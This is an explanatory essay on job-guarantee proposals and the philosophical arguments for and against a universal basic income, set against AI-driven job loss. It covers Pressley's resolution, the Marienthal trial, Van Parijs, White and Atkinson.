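A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. In the United States, Franklin D. Roosevelt called for a right to a "useful and remunerative" job in 1944. On 17 September 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley announced in a press release, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, that she had reintroduced a resolution that calls for such a guarantee but wouldn't create one. Under the proposed programme, every adult would have a legally enforceable right to a job with health care and union rights. The federal government would pay, and local authorities and communities would organise work such as looking after children and old people, running public transport and protecting the environment.

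Jobs under a federal guarantee would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Someone working 2,000 hours a year would earn at least $50,000, more than four times a UBI of $12,000. At that wage, ten million participants would cost $500 billion a year, not counting health care, supervisors and materials. Wages alone would match the $3.2 trillion gross cost of that UBI if about 65 million people took part.

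Unlike unemployment insurance, a job guarantee would help graduates who can't find a first job. It would also grow in a recession and shrink in a boom without any decision by Congress.

The number of participants is hard to predict because the programme would also attract people who already have jobs. A shop assistant on $17 an hour would gain $16,000 a year by moving to it. Pressley wants this competition to force low-wage employers to raise pay. Some would, but others would close or automate, so a guarantee meant to offset automation could encourage it.

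The government would also have to find useful work quickly for people with very different skills. Dynan and colleagues argue that the jobs must need little training or equipment, give workers a sense of purpose, and not replace many private jobs that produce the same thing. Construction fails the first condition because it needs far more skilled labour and machinery than it did in the 1930s. Care for children and old people could meet all three, since many families will want more of it than they can afford. But not every former accountant would be good at looking after someone with dementia, so care homes would need the power to turn away unsuitable workers. A legal right to a job also requires rules for participants who don't turn up.

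During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of about 50 million. The same share of today's labour force would be around ten million. Unemployment still stayed above 14 per cent from 1931 to the end of the decade, so a programme of that size would fall well short of a job guarantee if AI displaced workers on a similar scale.

Two bills would start smaller. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (Watson Coleman, 2026) would fund local pilots. According to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, areas could qualify under the Senate version if their unemployment rate was at least one and a half times the national rate. That threshold would currently be 6 per cent. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a bill that would tax large AI companies to pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure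 and care, and would raise the tax rate when unemployment rose. It would not guarantee everyone a job.

### Trials of public jobs

Austria tested a job guarantee in Marienthal itself. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a job to residents who had been unemployed for at least a year, after a short preparatory course that, like the job, was voluntary. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned about 60 people to start straight away or a few months later. Those who started first soon had more income and security, more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of status and purpose, though their physical health was no better. Long-term unemployment in the town also fell sharply compared with similar towns.

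These gains closely match Jahoda's list. But participants also received more money, so the trial, unlike the experiment in Bangladesh, can't show whether a payment of the same size without the job would have done as much. It is also much easier for a town to find work for a few dozen people than for a country to find it for millions.

There is some evidence of longer-lasting benefits from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in forests and parks during the Depression. In a study that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent, although it had no visible early effect on their wages or employment.

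If guaranteed jobs were as attractive as public jobs in the Gulf states have been, they could draw people away from work that the economy still needed. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, but their jobs have also been better paid, more secure and less demanding. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a government post opened rather than take a private job. When oil prices fell after 2014, governments found it hard to move citizens into private work.

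### Shorter weeks and earlier retirement

Governments could also share out the remaining work. If 100 people work 40 hours a week, the same 4,000 hours would employ 125 people for 32 hours each. But at the same hourly wage, the original 100 would lose a fifth of their pay. If employers had to keep weekly pay unchanged, an hour of work would cost them 25 per cent more, and they would have a stronger reason to automate it. A UBI could make up some of the lost pay, and the evidence on volunteering suggests that people may not need 40 hours a week to get the other benefits of work.

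This does little damage only if jobs are scarce and unemployed people can work the hours that others give up. The same is true when people work less because of a UBI.

Earlier retirement has the same limits, but it gives older workers who lose their jobs a respected status as well as an income. Dynan and colleagues suggest that in their scenario of permanent displacement, Congress could lower the age for a full Social Security pension, which it has raised from 65 to 67. One purpose of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older workers to make room for younger ones. Lowering the age would reverse decades of policy and add to the cost of an ageing population. Earlier retirement would also have to remain voluntary to avoid the harm of forced retirement.

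### The reply from supporters of a basic income

Supporters of a UBI can answer that this praise of work describes good jobs, which many people don't have. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 27 per cent of people said their job met their own definition of a good job, although 67 per cent thought it made a meaningful contribution. Chan and colleagues note that people who retire from physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. A basic income might give a warehouse worker with a bad back more dignity than another warehouse job would.

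Useful work also doesn't have to be paid. Official statistics don't count a woman as employed for looking after her father at home, though they do count a care assistant who does the same work for strangers. Under a job guarantee, the woman might have to leave her father with someone else to earn a wage looking after other people's parents. A basic income would let her stay with him, or study, without an official's approval. The government could instead count family care and study as guaranteed jobs, but the scheme would then be close to Atkinson's participation income, and someone would have to check who was caring or studying.

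Freedom to choose doesn't ensure that people will find something to replace work. In the Illinois and Texas trial, recipients used their extra time mostly for leisure, and their wellbeing improved only at first. However, they could expect to find another job if they wanted one, unlike people whose work had disappeared for good.

Chan and colleagues conclude that material support alone, such as a UBI, is valuable but "highly insufficient". They left trials of basic income out of their review, so this conclusion is based on evidence about other groups, such as the unemployed and retirees. They also find that people do best when they can choose, which doesn't favour public jobs alone. A government could pay a modest basic income and also offer public jobs, for less than $25 an hour because participants would already have the payment. That would let people turn down a bad placement, but the government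 would have to pay for both programmes.

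## Reasons for a basic income that do not depend on job loss

People argued for unconditional payments long before anyone worried about AI, and most of their arguments would still apply in an economy with a good job for everyone who wanted one. If any of those arguments is sound, a government has a reason to pay a basic income even if automation never reduces employment.

### Real freedom

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks a just society gives people the means to live as they choose as well as the legal right to do so. A cleaner with no savings is legally free to spend a year studying music, but can't afford to. Van Parijs calls the right and the means together "real freedom", and wants institutions to give as much of it as possible to the people who have least. In a 1991 essay reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), he concludes that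 justice requires the highest unconditional income an economy can sustain.

The payment has to be unconditional because a condition would favour one way of life over others. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, compare tying the money to work with tying it to how often people pray. People who work more would still have more income, because they would keep part of their wages on top of the payment.

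The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that people owe each other the particular things everyone needs to live as an equal, such as education and health care, rather than freedom in general. A government that paid out as much cash as possible might have too little left for these. Equal payments also make no allowance for a wheelchair user, who needs more money than other people to get around as freely. Van Parijs and Vanderborght accept that part of the payment could be provided as free schooling and health care. To decide how much, they ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own health or talents, though they admit that this gives only rough guidance.

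### A share in common wealth

An older argument treats the payment as rent. In the 1790s, Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. A farmer who cleared and ploughed a field owned the value this added but not the land itself, and so owed the community a ground rent.

Paine wanted to collect the rent when people died, by taking a tenth of what they left to their children and about a fifth of what they left to anyone else. He calculated that this would raise nearly £5.7 million a year in England, enough to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, with some left over for younger disabled people. He wanted to pay rich and poor alike because he saw the money as "not charity but a right".

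Paine's plan was not a UBI, because most adults under 50 would have received nothing in a typical year. If he had divided the fund equally among England's 7.5 million inhabitants, each would have received about 15 shillings a year, a thirteenth of the pension.

Alaska's dividend rests on the same idea. The oil belongs to the public, so residents receive equal shares of the returns whether or not they work. Anderson observes that Americans don't resent this unearned income, because it comes from owning something. But she warns that such dividends give voters a reason to allow more drilling and mining.

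An article from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) proposes a public fund that would pay everyone a dividend from AI's profits, because AI companies rely on public research, publicly educated workers, power grids and a vast archive of human culture.

The argument for sharing income from land equally is weaker when applied to AI. Nobody made the land, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else, but people wrote the books and software that AI models are trained on. Some wrote far more than others, which could be a reason to pay authors rather than everyone equally. Many authors also live in other countries, and a dividend for Americans would leave them out.

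Van Parijs and Vanderborght think most income in rich countries comes from inherited technology and institutions, so today's workers and owners can't claim to have created all of it. This broader claim doesn't depend on who contributed to AI.

### Freedom from other people's power

The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose essay is also in Widerquist and colleagues' collection, thinks people are unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. An employee who can't afford to lose a job has to stay on good terms with the boss, however kind the boss is, and a wife without an income has to stay within the limits her husband sets. A basic income would allow both to leave, and Pettit expects it to reduce the boss's and the husband's power over them even if they stay.

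This is a better argument for paying individuals than the one from job loss. A negative income tax based on household income would pay the wife nothing if her husband had a good salary, but a UBI would give her money of her own. Pettit also thinks a universal right would be harder for politicians to remove, and that people who relied on it would not have to identify themselves as a separate group.

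A basic income could give workers more bargaining power by letting them refuse bad jobs, but only if the payment is large enough to live on, at least for a while. In the Illinois and Texas trial, recipients of $1,000 a month did not get better jobs, which is some evidence against this argument. But those payments were temporary, and a permanent income would make it safer to refuse a job.

### Poverty relief that reaches people

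Other supporters mainly want to fix the faults of means-tested benefits. Writing about Britain in 1996, Atkinson pointed out that people claimed only about two-thirds of the money available under family credit, a benefit for low-paid parents, while nearly everyone eligible for benefits that had no income test claimed them. Means tests also discourage saving, and because they usually apply to a whole family, they can discourage the partner of an unemployed person from working.

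A UBI would also continue when someone's circumstances changed. People on means-tested benefits may turn down a temporary job because they don't know how soon the benefits would restart when it ended. Van Parijs and Vanderborght therefore prefer a payment that arrives automatically, even if it is too small to live on and poor people still need other benefits. They note that in the preliminary results of the Finnish trial, recipients were more confident of finding a job and better able to concentrate than the control group, though most still received conditional benefits.

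The weakness of this argument is that the same budget could give poor people more if the government didn't pay everyone. Supporters reply that programmes for the poor alone attract little political support and become less generous over time. Van Parijs and Vanderborght acknowledge that studies disagree about this, and that in nearly every country in one survey, more people supported means-tested benefits than a UBI.

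### The reciprocity objection

The strongest objection to a UBI is that people who are able to contribute shouldn't live off those who do. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite, pointed out that most people accept this principle as a matter of justice.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off, argued that people who surf all day off Malibu would have to support themselves. If a standard working day is eight hours, surfers have eight more hours of leisure than workers. Rawls counts this extra leisure as equal in value to the income and other advantages of the worst-off people who work full-time, so the surfers already have their share.

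Stuart White developed the objection in 1997. He argues that people who willingly share in the benefits of social cooperation should contribute if they can. He does not think people should receive only as much as they produce, because that would punish those born with less talent or with a disability.

White made an exception for wealth that nobody alive produced. Suppose five people arrive on an island and find machines left by earlier inhabitants who have died. They can divide the machines equally even if one of them doesn't want to work, because that person is not living off the others. The same applies to land and minerals. White therefore accepted a small UBI funded from such wealth, but didn't think it would cover basic needs.

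Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, argues that the objection is stronger if reciprocity limits what people owe each other in the first place. On this view, workers owe less to people who choose not to contribute. If reciprocity were only a duty to contribute in return for benefits, it might seem that people could escape it by refusing the benefits.

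Widerquist (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, replies that societies already let people who own enough property live without working. Before landowners fenced off Manhattan, someone could build a cabin there, gather firewood and fish in the Hudson. A homeless person can't do that today and has to work for somebody else to eat. Widerquist sees a UBI as compensation for this loss. He also considers taking away the owners' returns, giving everyone a plot of land, and forcing owners to do community service, but finds a UBI more practical.

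This is a good reply to anyone who requires work only from the poor. It is weaker against someone who also wants to tax large inheritances heavily, or who points out that many owners bought their shares with savings from wages. White later became more sympathetic, and in *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* he finds that three replies, including one based on inherited assets, together provide a powerful answer to the objection, though there may be other reasons of justice to impose conditions.

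### Jobs as scarce assets

Van Parijs answers the objection with an example of two equally talented people, Crazy and Lazy, who have equal shares of land. Crazy wants to earn a lot and needs more land, while Lazy prefers free time and rents his share to Crazy. Lazy now has an income without working, but he has given up something of equal value in exchange, the use of his land.

Van Parijs argues that good jobs are scarce. Employers often pay more than it takes to fill a post, because trained staff are costly to replace and better pay can make people work harder, so more people want these jobs than can have them. The difference between the actual wage and the wage at which applicants would no longer outnumber jobs is an "employment rent", which Van Parijs thinks everybody should share.

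Suppose 80 out of 100 people have jobs that pay $50,000, and the surplus of applicants would disappear at $40,000. Each job carries a rent of $10,000. The rents add up to $800,000, or $8,000 for each of the 100 people. Nobody can measure the rent on every job, so Van Parijs would tax wages instead. Surfers who received the money would be living on their share of the rents from scarce jobs that other people hold. The argument can apply even without unemployment, if many people in bad jobs could do better ones and would like to.

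White replies that jobs, unlike land, exist only because people cooperate, so only those willing to contribute should get a share of the rents. According to BIEN, David Piachaud, a professor of social policy, objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find work and those who don't want it. The difference matters because a surfer who never wanted a job loses nothing when someone else takes it.

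Gijs van Donselaar makes a similar criticism with an example about land, in a chapter that Widerquist and colleagues reprint. Lazy and Crazy each own two of four plots, but Lazy wants to farm one and Crazy wants to farm three. Crazy therefore has to pay Lazy for a plot that Lazy would never have used, and Crazy would be better off if Lazy didn't exist. Supporters can answer that ownership doesn't usually depend on use. A woman who inherits half of her parents' house can sell her half even if she never wanted to live there. But this answer assumes that everyone owns an equal share of the jobs, which critics deny. Birnbaum (2012), in *Jobs as Gifts*, defends the idea of equal ownership of jobs with qualifications, but calls it controversial and notes that Van Parijs's case for the highest sustainable payment relies heavily on it.

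### Atkinson's compromise

Atkinson thought voters would not accept an unconditional payment, so he proposed a payment with a condition but no means test. This participation income would go to people who work, look for work, study, care for someone or do approved voluntary work, and to people who are ill, disabled or retired. He wanted it to supplement social insurance rather than replace it.

He calculated that in 1992, Britain could have paid each qualifying adult £18.25 a week by abolishing income tax allowances and making a few other tax changes. Raising the basic rate of income tax from 25 to 35 per cent, and the higher rate to 50 per cent, would have roughly doubled the payment and taken more than 2.25 million people off means-tested benefits.

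The condition would have saved very little money. If everyone had met it, the payment would have fallen only from £18.25 to £17.75, which implies that the condition excluded about 3 per cent of adults. Officials would have had to check what everybody was doing in order to refuse this small group. The condition's main purpose was therefore to make the payment seem fair. Goodin, a political philosopher, thinks the scheme could reward people for good things they already do or become as oppressive as a harsh job centre, depending on what counts as useful and who decides. Van Parijs and Vanderborght doubt that the scheme would work but would accept it as a step towards a UBI.

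White has suggested time-limited support instead. Each young adult would receive an account of perhaps £40,000, with at least half reserved for purposes such as training or starting a business. They could spend the rest as they liked. This would let people leave a bad job or marriage, but it would not fund a lifetime without work.

### What automation changes

If automation made jobs scarce, the reciprocity objection would be weaker. White requires a contribution only from people who are able to make one, and Rawls says society must ensure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. This reasoning would apply equally to a graduate who can't find a first job and a clerk replaced by software, so nobody would have to show that AI caused a particular job loss. But job scarcity would only be a reason to stop requiring work from people without jobs, not to pay people who have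 them. The objection would also regain much of its force if the government offered everyone a useful public job.

Scarcer jobs would not necessarily justify a larger payment, even on Van Parijs's theory. Suppose automation reduces the 80 jobs in the example to 20. They still pay $50,000, but the wage would have to fall to $20,000 to eliminate the surplus of applicants. The rent on each job triples to $30,000, yet the total rent falls to $600,000, or $6,000 per person. Most of the income would go to the owners of the machines.

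Large returns to those owners would strengthen the claim to a share of common wealth, even if everybody still had a job. Some of these returns come from land, minerals and inherited knowledge, which White would let everyone share. But most of the people who build AI chips and data centres are still alive, so his exception for inherited machines covers little of this equipment.

The arguments also imply different payments:

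| Reason for the payment | What determines its size | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Real freedom | The most the economy can sustain | Larger if the government can tax the extra output |
| Common wealth | The value of shared assets per person | Larger if those assets become more valuable |
| Lost access to land | What people could live on without an employer | None |
| Freedom from other people's power | Enough to leave a job or a marriage | None, but people may need it for longer |
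| Poverty relief | The cost of basic needs | Depends on prices |

Van Donselaar shows why a government may be able to pay more than it owes. If Crazy wanted to farm only two of the four plots, she would have no reason to rent any of Lazy's land, and Lazy's spare plot would be worth nothing. The government could still tax Crazy's crops every year and give Lazy the money, but Lazy's share of the land would not entitle him to it. Likewise, AI could make a high UBI affordable, but that alone would not mean people have a right to it.

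### Whether to campaign on AI

Van Parijs and Vanderborght say their case for a basic income is "emphatically not based" on robots suddenly taking millions of jobs, though they think technology strengthens it by widening the gap between high and low earners. Campaigners who tie a basic income to a forecast of mass unemployment may lose voters' support if the forecast is wrong.

BIEN's article accepts that the case for a basic income never depended on a forecast of job loss, and its author thought Andrew Yang was too early in using automation to justify one in 2020. But it argues that a UBI is now urgent because AI can hurt people without making them officially unemployed, for example by lowering freelance rates or reducing the number of first jobs. It also warns against relying on the most extreme predictions.

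The article reports that American employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, then the highest monthly number on record. That was 40 per cent of all announced cuts, up from 7 per cent in January, but the article concedes that companies have an incentive to blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting. A campaign built on such figures could look alarmist if they later fell. But Van Parijs and Vanderborght acknowledge that fear of robots has done much to make UBI popular, so supporters who refuse to appeal to that fear may find it harder to get attention.
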